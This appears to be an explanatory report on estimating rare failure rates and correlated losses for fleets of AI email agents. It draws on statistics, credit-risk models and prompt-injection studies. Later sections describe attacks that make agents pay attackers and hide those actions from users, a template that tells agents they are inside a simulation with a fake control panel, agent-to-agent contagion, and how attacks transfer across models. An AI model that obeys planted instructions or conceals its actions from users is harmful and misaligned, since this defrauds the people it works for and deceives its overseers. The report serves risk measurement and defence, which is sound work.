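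In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for training the model only to leak less. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error shrank by a little less than half. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. A model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, although a check of longer replies found no sign of this. The method is more useful to developers than to the example company, which may rent its model and be unable to retrain it.

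### Reweighting failures from a less safe model

Importance sampling deals with rare outputs. The tester samples from a modified model that fails more often and then corrects for the modification. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the deployed model writes output *y*, let *r*(*y*) be the same probability for the modified model, and let *h*(*y*) be 1 if *y* is a failure and 0 otherwise. The deployed model's failure rate is

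*P* = Σ *p*(*y*) *h*(*y*) = Σ *r*(*y*) × [*p*(*y*)/*r*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*)

The two sums are equal because the *r*(*y*) cancels. But the right-hand sum is an average over the modified model's outputs, so the tester can estimate it from *k* samples of that model:

estimate of *P* = (1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*y*)/*r*(*y*) over the failures

Each failure has a weight of *p*(*y*)/*r*(*y*) instead of 1. The estimate is correct on average as long as the modified model can produce every failure the deployed model can.

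Suppose an agent follows the instructions in a certain email once in 10,000 readings, and a modified version follows them 20% of the time. If the modification makes every failing output 2,000 times more likely, each failure has a weight of 1/2,000. In 1,000 runs, the modified agent will fail about 200 times, so the original agent's estimated failure rate is (200/2,000)/1,000, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 6% of that estimate. Sampling the original agent directly would take 2.5 million runs to reach the same precision.

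In practice, the savings are smaller because no modification raises the probability of every failure equally. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no failure, so it supports estimates only down to about 1 in 10,000. An estimate such as 5 in a trillion depends on the mathematics and on the untested assumption that the modified model fails in the same ways as the original.

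The technique is weak when the modified model seldom produces a particular type of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on the same technique, calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the weights extremely large and the estimate unreliable, even when the modified model fails often overall.

Suppose half of the agent's 1-in-10,000 chance of failure comes from direct payments to the attacker and half from changes to a supplier's saved bank details. The modified model makes the payment 20% of the time but changes the bank details only once in 100,000 runs. In 99% of tests with 1,000 samples, no bank detail changes and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other 1%, one change appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 50 times too high. These errors cancel out when averaged over all tests. A tester who saw 200 failures in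 a single test would have no reason to suspect that another kind of failure was missing.

### Measuring where failures are common

In October 2026, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combined reweighting with extrapolation. ALE arranges variants of one model along a scale on which failures become more common, with the safety-trained model at the bottom. It measures the failure rate at one point where failures are frequent and follows a straight line back down:

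ln *P*(target) = ln *P*(measured) − distance × slope

Finding the slope would normally require measurements at several points. ALE gets it from a single batch, because the slope of ln *P* equals the average, over the failing outputs, of how fast each output's log probability rises along the scale. Those rates can be calculated from the model's token probabilities with little extra computation. ALE chooses the point at which to measure using a preliminary scan, which takes less computation and doesn't require anyone to label outputs as failures.

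In the researchers' main example, a model completes a line of code that compares two secret values, and it fails if the code's running time can reveal them. Direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand runs to measure the failure rate before and after safety training. ALE used one batch of 1,024 runs, of which 124 failed, at a distance of 5.5 from the safety-trained model. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated rate would be about 1 in 55,000. Over this distance, a 10% error in the slope in either direction would change the estimate by a factor of 2.4.

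ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 comparisons, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. The same batches show how serious under-coverage can be. For one programming task, none of the failing programs in the direct sample appeared among the amplified failures, and reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, while ALE's straight line was only 1.3 times too high. For another task, the line was five times too high and reweighting was off by a factor of 1.3. Calculating both estimates from the same batch takes almost no extra work, and a large gap between them is a useful warning.

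Reichherzer and colleagues tested a single 8-billion-parameter model on fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method also needs the full token probabilities of the model before and after safety training, which a developer has but a customer usually doesn't.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

A rare event may be the end of a chain of events that are each fairly common. If an agent has to pass through stages *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ to reach a failure, then

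P(failure) = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂, given *F*₁) × P(*F*₃, given *F*₂)

Suppose an agent that reads a certain attack email treats the planted instruction as part of its task 5% of the time. When it does, it drafts the payment 2% of the time, and it submits 10% of the drafts. The chance of a payment is 5% × 2% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000. A tester could run the agent 1,000 times, save the roughly 50 runs that pass the first stage, continue from those saved states 1,000 times, and then continue from the resulting drafts another 1,000 times. If the saved runs are representative, these 3,000 partial runs estimate the chance of a payment with a standard error of about 28% of the estimate. Direct testing would take about 130,000 full runs to reach the same precision.

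When a failure has no natural stages, the tester can use a graded measure of severity. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this in a method called RARETRAP. It needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models. They applied it mainly to runaway answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste money. The procedure has four steps:

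1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a stated distribution, run the model on them and record the length of each answer.
2. Keep the prompts behind the longest 10% of answers, and make the shortest of those answers the new threshold.
3. Change the kept prompts slightly at random, accepting a change only if the answer still passes the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target length, then multiply the shares.

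For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the final prompts reached 20,000 tokens. After 3,700 runs, the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The same number of direct runs would have produced about one answer that long, too few to estimate a rate.

Eshra and colleagues warn that these probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The prompts are random strings of tokens, and few users write anything similar. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The way prompts are drawn also depends on a small auxiliary model, and replacing it changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The method can still compare models, since under one shared set of prompts the chance of a runaway answer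 ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The average results agreed with direct sampling in four settings, but the researchers make no claim about accuracy at lower probabilities.

Splitting works only if the graded measure increases as the failure gets closer. Answer length does so by definition, because a 20,000-token answer must first pass 8,000 tokens. A prompt injection may have no such intermediate stage. If a particular phrase makes an agent make a payment immediately, and similar phrases have no effect, the procedure will move towards other failures and miss this one. *SCARCE* (2026) describes a similar problem with attacks on chatbots, which it argues have no natural measure of severity, and instead learns one from a model's internal activity.

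*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a single answer as the model writes it. The method periodically shifts sampling effort towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in failure. It samples only from the original model, so it avoids the mismatch between two models, but it uses internal signals to identify these answers.

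*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another splitting method, which returns an estimate of exactly zero less often. It also proposes a way to score estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. This scoring suits the example fleet because the company might buy unnecessary controls if an estimate is ten times too high, but could face losses it hasn't prepared for if the estimate is ten times too low.

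Splitting also gives the tester a collection of severe cases, which may be more useful than the failure rate to a company that wants to fix its agents. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) distinguish estimating how often rare events occur from exploring what they look like, and describe the field as still in its infancy.

### Estimating from a model's internals

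All of these methods have to produce failures, or at least near misses, to count them. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out a programme for estimating the probability of failure without producing either. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The researchers describe the whole distribution of inputs mathematically, rather than running individual inputs, and calculate approximately how the numbers are distributed after each layer. The distribution after the last layer gives a probability of failure, even if no known input causes one.

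Suppose a model fails only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance of failure is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low to measure by sampling. But if they always switched on together, the chance would be 1 in 100, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the analyst understands how the features are related. An attacker would look for an input that activates all 20.

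The simplest version describes each layer with a multidimensional bell curve, defined by an average and a set of correlations. A more complex one looks for features that combine independently. Both tend to describe typical behaviour well and the tail badly, because the usual measures of fit give little weight to rare events. The Alignment Research Center says that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. Companies cannot use the programme's work for now, but it is the only approach here meant to detect a danger without first finding an example of it.

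### Multi-step agents and chosen inputs

Unlike the chatbots in most of these experiments, an agent that handles email takes many steps and reads text that attackers choose.

The formula is harder to use when an agent takes many steps. Angell and colleagues extend it to conversations by multiplying the weights from every turn, but they did not test this extension. The multiplied weights quickly become uneven across runs. If the weight at each step has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5, independently of the others, then after 20 steps about 3,300 runs give only as much information as one equally weighted run. A tester could reduce the problem by modifying the model only at the step where it reads the attack, since the weights at all other steps would then be 1. The formula also requires a simulation of whatever replies to the model, which for an email agent includes the mailbox and the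 payment service.

Splitting fits agents better because their work already has stages, such as reading, drafting and submitting. The tester needs an environment that can return to a saved state, so that 1,000 runs can continue from the same half-finished draft. This is easy with a simulated mailbox but impossible with a live bank account. A company that rents its model can use both splitting and extrapolation from repeated runs.

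Inputs chosen by an attacker are a deeper problem, because every estimate in this section is a rate for a particular source of inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be almost identical by the usual measures, yet their highest scores can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. When they fitted the line to the mildest family of attacks in their password game and applied it to the other families, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training the model on samples from both sources brought the error back down, but a company can't do this for attacks that nobody has written yet.

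There appears to be no published estimate of a rare failure rate for a tool-using agent whose attacker adapts to its defences, though some studies address parts of the problem. *SCARCE* estimates how often a model breaks its safety rules when a given share of its users are adversaries. The analyst can vary that share, but raising it does not make the attackers more skilled. Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on an agent that had to cross a grid over many steps while avoiding traps, but a random generator, rather than an attacker, produced the layouts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* cites large numbers of continuously running agents as its motivation but studies the outputs of language models.

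A partial solution is to treat the attacker as the source of inputs and ask how likely the attacker is to succeed, as the Alignment Research Center suggests doing with a red team. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues can then describe a thief who drafts *n* emails, tries them all on a private copy of the agent and sends only the best. In the worked fit, a thief who drafts 10,000 emails finds one that works 10% of the time. Sending that email to all 10,000 agents would compromise about 1,000 of them and cause $10 million in losses.

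This figure is a better guide to the risk from a skilled attacker than the average rate, but it is not an upper limit on that risk, because it assumes the thief drafts emails at random. The adaptive searches that broke published defences learned from each failure and would probably need far fewer drafts.

Jones and colleagues point out that their method can also run during deployment, where it depends less on the test resembling real use. Each month, the example company could take 1,000 of the attacks it has blocked or discovered, run each one 100 times in a simulated mailbox, and refit the line to the highest scores. At 8 cents a run, this would cost $8,000 a month. With 100 runs per attack, the company could not detect chances of success much below 1%, but the attacks most likely to succeed are above that level. If a new email scored far above the line, the company would know that attackers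 had found a technique its forecast did not cover, and it could respond before the same email reached the rest of the fleet.

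## How correlation changes the loss of many agents

In the example fleet, one email sent to all 10,000 agents compromises 20 of them on average, whether they respond independently or all respond alike. But it can realistically compromise the whole fleet only if they respond alike.

Failures are correlated when one agent's failure makes another's more likely. As long as each agent's chance of failure stays the same, correlation doesn't change the expected total loss, because that is the sum of the agents' expected losses. But it does change how the losses are spread over the years, and therefore the value at risk and the expected shortfall.

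### Common causes, contagion and reuse

A common cause is one event that makes many agents fail together. In the example fleet, it could be an instruction worded so that the shared model obeys it, a broken update to the shared email filter, a software release that pays every invoice twice, or a false entry in a supplier directory that all the agents consult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that applications in health care, finance and education now rely on a few models, so a fault in one model can affect every application built on it.

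Engineers have studied common-cause failures for almost five decades without agreeing on a definition. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote a nuclear industry definition that requires the faults to exist at the same time or within a short interval. A NASA guide counts any failures during the same mission that share a cause. An attack that empties a different agent's account each day for three months fits NASA's definition better than the nuclear one. The timing affects the size of the loss because the company has time to stop a slow attack but not one that finishes in a minute.

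In contagion, one agent's failure causes another's. A compromised agent might forward the planted instruction to colleagues whose agents also obey it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, distinguishes contagion, which needs contact between agents, from cases where one prompt can cause every agent built on the same model to fail even if they never communicate. Contagion can also happen without an attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes chains in which an agent accepts another's mistake as valid input and passes it on, often with wider consequences at each step.

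Attackers can also link failures by reusing an attack that works. A thief who has robbed the company through one agent will send the same email to others, perhaps starting with those that control the most money. If the emails go out one after another, the company can interrupt the attack, which it can't do with a faulty update that reaches every agent at once. These mechanisms often combine, since both reuse and contagion work better when the agents share a model. They still need different remedies, because blocking messages between agents stops contagion but not a thief who emails each agent directly.

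### The spread of the yearly total

Each agent in the fleet has a chance *p* of 73/10,000, or 0.73%, of being compromised in a year. Let *r* be the correlation between the failures of any two agents. The variance of the number of failures among *N* agents is

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent agents. The bracket adds the effect of correlation between pairs of agents. A fleet of 10,000 agents has about 50 million pairs, so a very small *r* can have a large effect on the variance.

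With *r* = 0, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 8.5 agents, or about $85,000. With *r* = 0.01, the bracket equals 101 and the standard deviation rises about tenfold, to 86 agents or $860,000, while the mean stays at 73. Even a correlation of 0.0001 would double the variance. A correlation of 0.01 is hard to notice between any two agents, because if one falls, the chance that the other falls in the same year rises only from 0.73% to 1.7%.

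The formula also limits how much a company gains by spreading its money over more agents. The standard deviation of the share of agents that fail is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*r*] )

As *N* grows, the term 1/*N* approaches zero but *r* remains. With *r* = 0.01, the standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points for 100 agents, 0.86 for 10,000 and 0.85 for a million. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in simulated financial markets, also predicts that correlated risk persists as the population grows. When the market information was adversarial, the agents' participation produced a tracking error (the distance from a benchmark) five to seven times that of a baseline with only noise, because the agents failed together.

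### One attack that takes every agent

If the fleet has an average of 73 compromises a year and they are all independent, its 99% value at risk is about $940,000 and its 99% expected shortfall is about $970,000. If instead an average of only 23 are independent, and the other 50 come from a 0.5% chance each year that a single attack compromises all 10,000 agents (0.5% of 10,000 is 50), the expected loss is still $730,000.

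The loss may exceed the 99% value at risk in 1% of years. The fleet-wide attack accounts for half of those years, which leaves 0.5% for years with unusually many independent compromises. When the average is 23 independent compromises a year, more than 36 occur in less than 0.5% of years. The value at risk is therefore about $360,000, a fall of more than 60%, even though the company now faces a possible loss of $100 million.

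The expected shortfall rises to about $50 million because half of the worst 1% of years include the fleet-wide attack, which costs $100 million, and the other half are ordinary bad years that cost less than $500,000.

Value at risk falls in this example only because the attack happens in fewer than one year in a hundred. If the same average of 50 compromises a year came from a 2% annual chance of an attack that compromises 2,500 agents, the 99% value at risk and the expected shortfall would both be about $25 million. A company that reports only one of these measures at one level can make its risk look better or worse by changing how often a disaster occurs, even if the average annual loss stays the same.

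There is a 95% chance that ten years of the fleet's records would include no fleet-wide attack. The records would then show about 23 compromises and $230,000 in losses a year, with no more variation than if the compromises were independent. An analyst would estimate *r* at about zero, although the true value is 0.68, and the fleet would look safer than one with 73 independent compromises a year.

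Credit risk shows the same effect. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, consider 100 borrowers, each with a 0.3% chance of default. Under a beta-binomial model, the 99% value at risk falls from nine defaults to four and then to none as the correlation rises from 1/6 to 1/2 to 5/6. When the average is fixed, higher correlation concentrates the defaults in fewer years, until years with any defaults are rarer than one in a hundred.

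Concentration doesn't lower expected shortfall in this way. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) proves that stronger dependence on a common factor makes the loss larger in convex order. So if two portfolios have the same average loss, the more dependent one has at least as high an expected shortfall at every confidence level.

### Why one correlation leaves the tail open

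A company that somehow knew both *p* and *r* still couldn't calculate its tail loss. To see why, suppose that each year has its own chance of compromise, *Q*, which applies to every agent, and that the agents fail independently once *Q* is given. The average of *Q* is *p*, and the correlation is

*r* = variance of *Q* / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

So *r* determines the variance of *Q* but not the shape of its distribution. In a fleet of 10,000 agents, the share that fails in a bad year is very close to *Q*, so the losses in the worst years depend on how often *Q* is very high.

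In the common-shock model above, *Q* is about 0.23% in most years and 100% in one year out of 200. The beta-binomial model, used earlier for scenarios of different difficulty, can also describe years of different danger by drawing *Q* from a beta distribution. The table compares the two models at the same correlations, with an expected loss of $730,000 in every row.

| Model | Correlation *r* | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall | Yearly chance of losing more than half the fleet |
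|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | $0.94 million | $0.97 million | practically zero |
| Beta-binomial | 0.01 | $3.9 million | $4.9 million | practically zero |
| Common shock | 0.01 | $0.93 million | $1.7 million | 1 in 13,600 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.68 | $22 million | $65 million | 0.65% |
| Common shock | 0.68 | $0.36 million | $50 million | 0.5% |

At *r* = 0.68, the value at risk under the beta-binomial model is about 60 times that under the common-shock model. The beta-binomial fleet has no compromises in 96% of years, while the common-shock fleet has about 23 compromises in nearly every year. At *r* = 0.01, the beta-binomial model gives a worse 1-in-100 year than the common-shock model but practically rules out losing half the fleet, which remains possible under the common shock.

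An analyst can calculate the beta-binomial's parameters β₁ and β₂ from the average and variance of many years' counts. The common-shock model requires the rate of independent compromises, which is in the fleet's records, but it also requires the yearly chance and reach of a shock, which are usually missing from them.

Fontana and colleagues measured how much the loss distribution can still vary once the average and the correlation are known. For 100 borrowers with a default chance of 1.7% and a correlation of 1/6, the 99% value at risk can be anywhere from 2 to 55 defaults. The beta-binomial model gives 29, but the default chance and correlation alone are no reason to prefer that figure to either extreme.

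The choice of model matters less for moderately bad years than for extreme ones. According to *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022), the average and the correlation matter most outside the extreme percentiles, while the tail of the number of defaults follows the tail of *Q*. *Moody's Correlated Binomial Default Distributions for Inhomogeneous Portfolios* compares several models for 30 borrowers, with a default probability of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1. The models produce almost the same distribution except in the tails.

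Standard models don't necessarily fit market data either. *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution* derives a default distribution from the market prices of credit products, and finds that its correlations behave quite differently from those of the beta-binomial and the Gaussian copula, a common credit model. The company therefore has to ask which events could cause many agents to fail at once, and how many agents each event could affect. A list of the models, filters, updates and data sources that agents share is more useful for this than a precise estimate of *r*.

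### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers met the same problem in redundant equipment. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps but needs only one, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each pump's failures comes from a common cause that disables both:

P(both fail) = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

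With β = 5%, both pumps fail about 51 times in a million, and 50 of those failures come from the common cause. A third pump would barely help, because the common cause would disable it too.

In the fleet's common-shock example, β is 50/73, or 68%. This is almost equal to the pairwise correlation, as it always is in this model when failures are rare. A common cause adds to the danger for the reactor, which is in danger only if every pump fails. In the fleet, however, every failure costs money, and a higher β with the same *p* only moves losses from many ordinary years into a few very bad ones.

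A safeguard is more like the second pump. Suppose another agent reviews each payment and misses 1% of the fraudulent ones in tests. If its mistakes were independent of the first agent's, fewer than one of the 73 compromises a year would get past it. If 20% of the texts that deceive the first agent also deceive the reviewer, about 15 would. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises this concern about software that one generative model writes, defends and tests, because the same distribution produces all three, so their errors are correlated. Such a failure is hard to notice because, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out, a human operator sees only agreement when every agent makes the same mistake, and agreement usually counts as evidence that the answer is right.

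To estimate β, engineers need failure records that give the cause of each failure and the number of components affected. Companies in some industries pool these records. In the example fleet, β is the share of compromised agents that were compromised in fleet-wide attacks. On average there would be one fleet-wide attack for every 4,600 individual compromises, so an analyst who counted events instead of agents would estimate β at 0.02% rather than 68%.

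Even if every attack were counted correctly, showing that the yearly chance of a fleet-wide attack is below 0.5% would take about 600 years without one, by the rule of three. Combining one year's records from 600 companies would be a good substitute only if their fleets failed independently. They may not, because a failure at one model provider can cause losses at many insured firms at once (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*). If all 600 companies rent the same model, their year of records could provide little more evidence than one company's.

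The company can learn more about an attack's reach than about its frequency. Whenever an attack compromises one agent, the company could replay it against simulated copies of 200 other agents and record how many are compromised. This would also test the model's assumption that a common cause disables every component. More detailed versions, such as the alpha-factor model, instead estimate what share of events disables one component, two components and so on. For a fleet, it might be sensible to group events by whether they compromise one agent, 2 to 100, 101 to 1,000, or more.

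### The one-factor model and joint extremes

Banks often model the defaults of many borrowers with a single shared factor. Each borrower *i* has a hidden financial strength

*Aᵢ* = √κ × *Z* + √(1 − κ) × *εᵢ*

where *Z* is the state of the economy and *εᵢ* is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. A borrower defaults when *Aᵢ* falls below a threshold, chosen so that this happens with probability *p*. For agents, *Z* could describe how well the shared model and filters withstand the year's attacks, and *εᵢ* the mail and settings of one agent. In a year with a given *Z*, each agent's chance of compromise is

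*Q* = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √κ × *Z*] / √(1 − κ) )

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The parameter to estimate is κ, the correlation between hidden strengths, which credit analysts call asset correlation. It differs from *r*, the correlation between failures. For this fleet, an *r* of 0.01 corresponds to a κ of about 0.12. An analyst who mistakenly entered 0.01 for κ would get an *r* of about 0.0006 and calculate a 2.6-fold rise in the standard deviation instead of a tenfold rise.

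Banks can estimate κ from long default histories or from how companies' share prices move together. Share prices are especially useful because they carry information even in years when nobody defaults. Agents have no share price, so the nearest substitute is to run the same attacks many times on different agents and compare their chances of compromise. These measurements would mostly describe ordinary attacks, so applying the model to the worst attacks would require extrapolation.

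The model is weakest in that extrapolation. With *r* = 0.01, the fleet's 99% value at risk is about $4.1 million, close to the beta-binomial figure. But the model's probability of losing more than half the fleet in a year is below 1 in 100 billion, compared with 1 in 13,600 under the common shock.

The difference comes from tail dependence, which is the chance that one variable is in its worst *q* share of outcomes given that another is in its own worst *q* share, as *q* approaches zero. Tail dependence is a property of the copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how the variables depend on each other, whatever the distribution of each one. The one-factor model has a Gaussian copula, which is the dependence structure of a multivariate normal distribution, and its tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1.

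If two agents have κ = 0.5 and the first has a strength of −*x*, the second has an average strength of −*x*/2, with a standard deviation of 0.87. To be as weak as the first, the second must fall another *x*/2 below that average through its own bad luck, and this gap grows with *x*. When the first agent is exactly at its 1-in-100 level, the second is at least as weak 9% of the time. This falls to 1.6% at the 1-in-10,000 level and 0.3% at the 1-in-a-million level. Under the common shock with β = 68%, the second agent fails at least 68% of the time when the first does, however rare failures are.

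The Gaussian copula therefore understates joint extremes whenever one event can make all the agents fail. A common alternative, the Student *t* copula, divides all the hidden strengths by the same random number, so they can all become extreme together. With a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, its tail dependence is about 25%. The degrees of freedom control how often joint extremes occur. An analyst has to estimate the degrees of freedom from years in which many failures happened together, and the example fleet has no such years.

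Analysts can also model calm periods and crises separately. *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* (2025) uses a one-factor Gaussian model for calm periods and a contagion model for crises. The paper uses the Gaussian model because it is easy to calibrate and familiar to regulators, and notes that a model with fatter tails could replace it. For the fleet, this approach adds another unknown, the yearly chance of a crisis, but the company has to state that chance explicitly instead of leaving it implicit in the choice of copula.

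### Contagion between agents

Contagion adds compromises, so it raises the expected loss as well as the spread. Epidemiologists describe it with a reproduction number *R*, here the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises directly. If *R* is below 1, each initial compromise leads on average to

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

compromises in total, including itself. With *R* = 0.5, the fleet's 73 initial compromises become about 146 and the expected loss doubles to $1.46 million. If the number of agents that each one compromises follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation rises by a factor of (1 − *R*)^(−3/2), or 2.8.

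If *R* is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early by chance or spreads until few susceptible agents remain. When compromised agents choose their targets at random, the share *z* of the fleet that a large outbreak reaches satisfies

1 − *z* = e^(−*Rz*)

With *R* = 2, the solution is about 80%, which means 8,000 compromised agents and a loss of $80 million. Under the same Poisson assumption, a single compromise also has an 80% chance of starting an outbreak of this size. With 73 initial compromises a year, at least one large outbreak a year would be almost certain.

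For an email fleet, *R* is the number of other agents that a compromised agent writes to before someone stops it, multiplied by the chance that each message compromises its recipient. At the fleet's average of 0.2% per attack, a compromised agent must write to 500 others for *R* to reach 1. But a message that has just compromised one agent is much more likely than the average attack to compromise another. If it works on 20% of agents with the same model, *R* reaches 1 when the compromised agent writes to five of them. Leung and colleagues list "AI worms" among their threats and treat them largely as a way for indirect prompt injection to spread.

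Making each agent more reliable therefore reduces both the number of initial failures and how far they spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes this for errors that agents pass on, and the same reasoning applies to attacks. If *R* is 0.6, the 73 initial compromises become about 182. Halving the chance that a message works halves both the initial compromises and *R*, so the total falls to about 52 and the loss falls by 71% rather than 50%.

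Because *R* is an average, it can be low even when a few agents can reach many others. Suppose one agent in 1,000 can write to the whole fleet and the rest can write to no other agent. If each message has a 0.2% chance of compromising the agent that receives it, *R* is only 0.02, but compromising one of the well-connected agents leads to about 20 more compromises. If the message works on every agent, compromising a well-connected agent would lead to the loss of the whole fleet. The company should therefore record how many others each agent can reach, as well as the average.

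The company can count the messages its agents send to one another from its logs, and use security drills to measure how long it takes to stop a compromised agent. To measure the chance that a message compromises its recipient, the company could plant a harmless instruction in a simulated copy of the fleet, telling each agent to add a marker to its next messages and pass the instruction on. The number of new markers per affected agent estimates *R*. The simulation has to run for as long as a real compromise would go unnoticed. If it covers one day of messages but the company usually takes a week to react, the estimate could be about seven times too low.

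## Evidence on whether models and safeguards fail together

The example company could limit the damage from one attack by running several models or adding safeguards around each model. Either measure helps only if the parts fail on different attacks. Researchers have measured how often an attack on one model works on another (transfer), how often models make the same mistakes, and how much a safeguard adds to a model's own resistance.

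### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan held with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as email and shopping, 15 involved coding, and eight involved operating a computer through its screen.

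Participants wrote text for one place that an outsider could control, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message hid this from the user. In one scenario, participants had to get an agent sorting mail to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

In total, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in every scenario, while Opus 4.5 did so in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

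These rates understate compromises as defined here because they exclude cases where the agent took the harmful action but didn't conceal it, such as paying a thief and then telling its user. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about half of those also passed the concealment check. For Opus 4.5, about 24% of harmful actions passed the check, so it followed planted instructions roughly four times as often as its 0.5% rate would imply.

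In other respects the rates are higher than a company should expect. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. The organisers had vendors switch off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. The bound does not cover attackers who respond to an agent over several turns, which they did not study.

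### Which attacks transfer

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others, except where a model could not process images. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on more robust ones. None of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they worked on the more vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time.

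Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a weakness that most models share, while simpler attacks also work on a weak model. Alternatively, the few scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed may have been the ones where every model was weak, in which case the 44 attacks succeeded partly because of the setting. That would not reduce the risk of joint failure in the example fleet, since all its agents work in the same setting.

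The lower end of the 44% to 81% range is based on only 44 attacks, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and larger if attacks in the same scenario tend to succeed together. Participants could also adapt a trick they had seen work on one model for use on another, which the researchers say may inflate transfer.

Running each attack only once per model has the opposite effect, because it can make transfer look rarer than it is. Many attacks failed when repeated on the same model they had beaten, and even on the robust Claude and GPT models, only somewhat more than half worked again. Some attacks that seemed not to transfer may therefore have succeeded on another try.

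A single attack template, with only small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel whose orders the agent had to obey. The 63 successful attacks built on this template all came from one participant. The researchers identified the template by grouping successful attacks, so nobody knows how often it failed.

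Attacks developed on a free open model would be cheaper for a thief, but so far they seem to work badly against agents running better models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attacks optimised with access to an open model's internals did not transfer to leading models. The paper does not settle whether this protection will last as open models catch up. A thief who pays for access to a robust model and finds an attack that works on it is much more likely to succeed.

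### Transfer in the TRAP benchmark

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found a similar pattern on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail. They combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 persuasive texts to make 630 cases, and ran each case on six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. GPT-5 clicked in 13% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%.

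Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 also succeeded against the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

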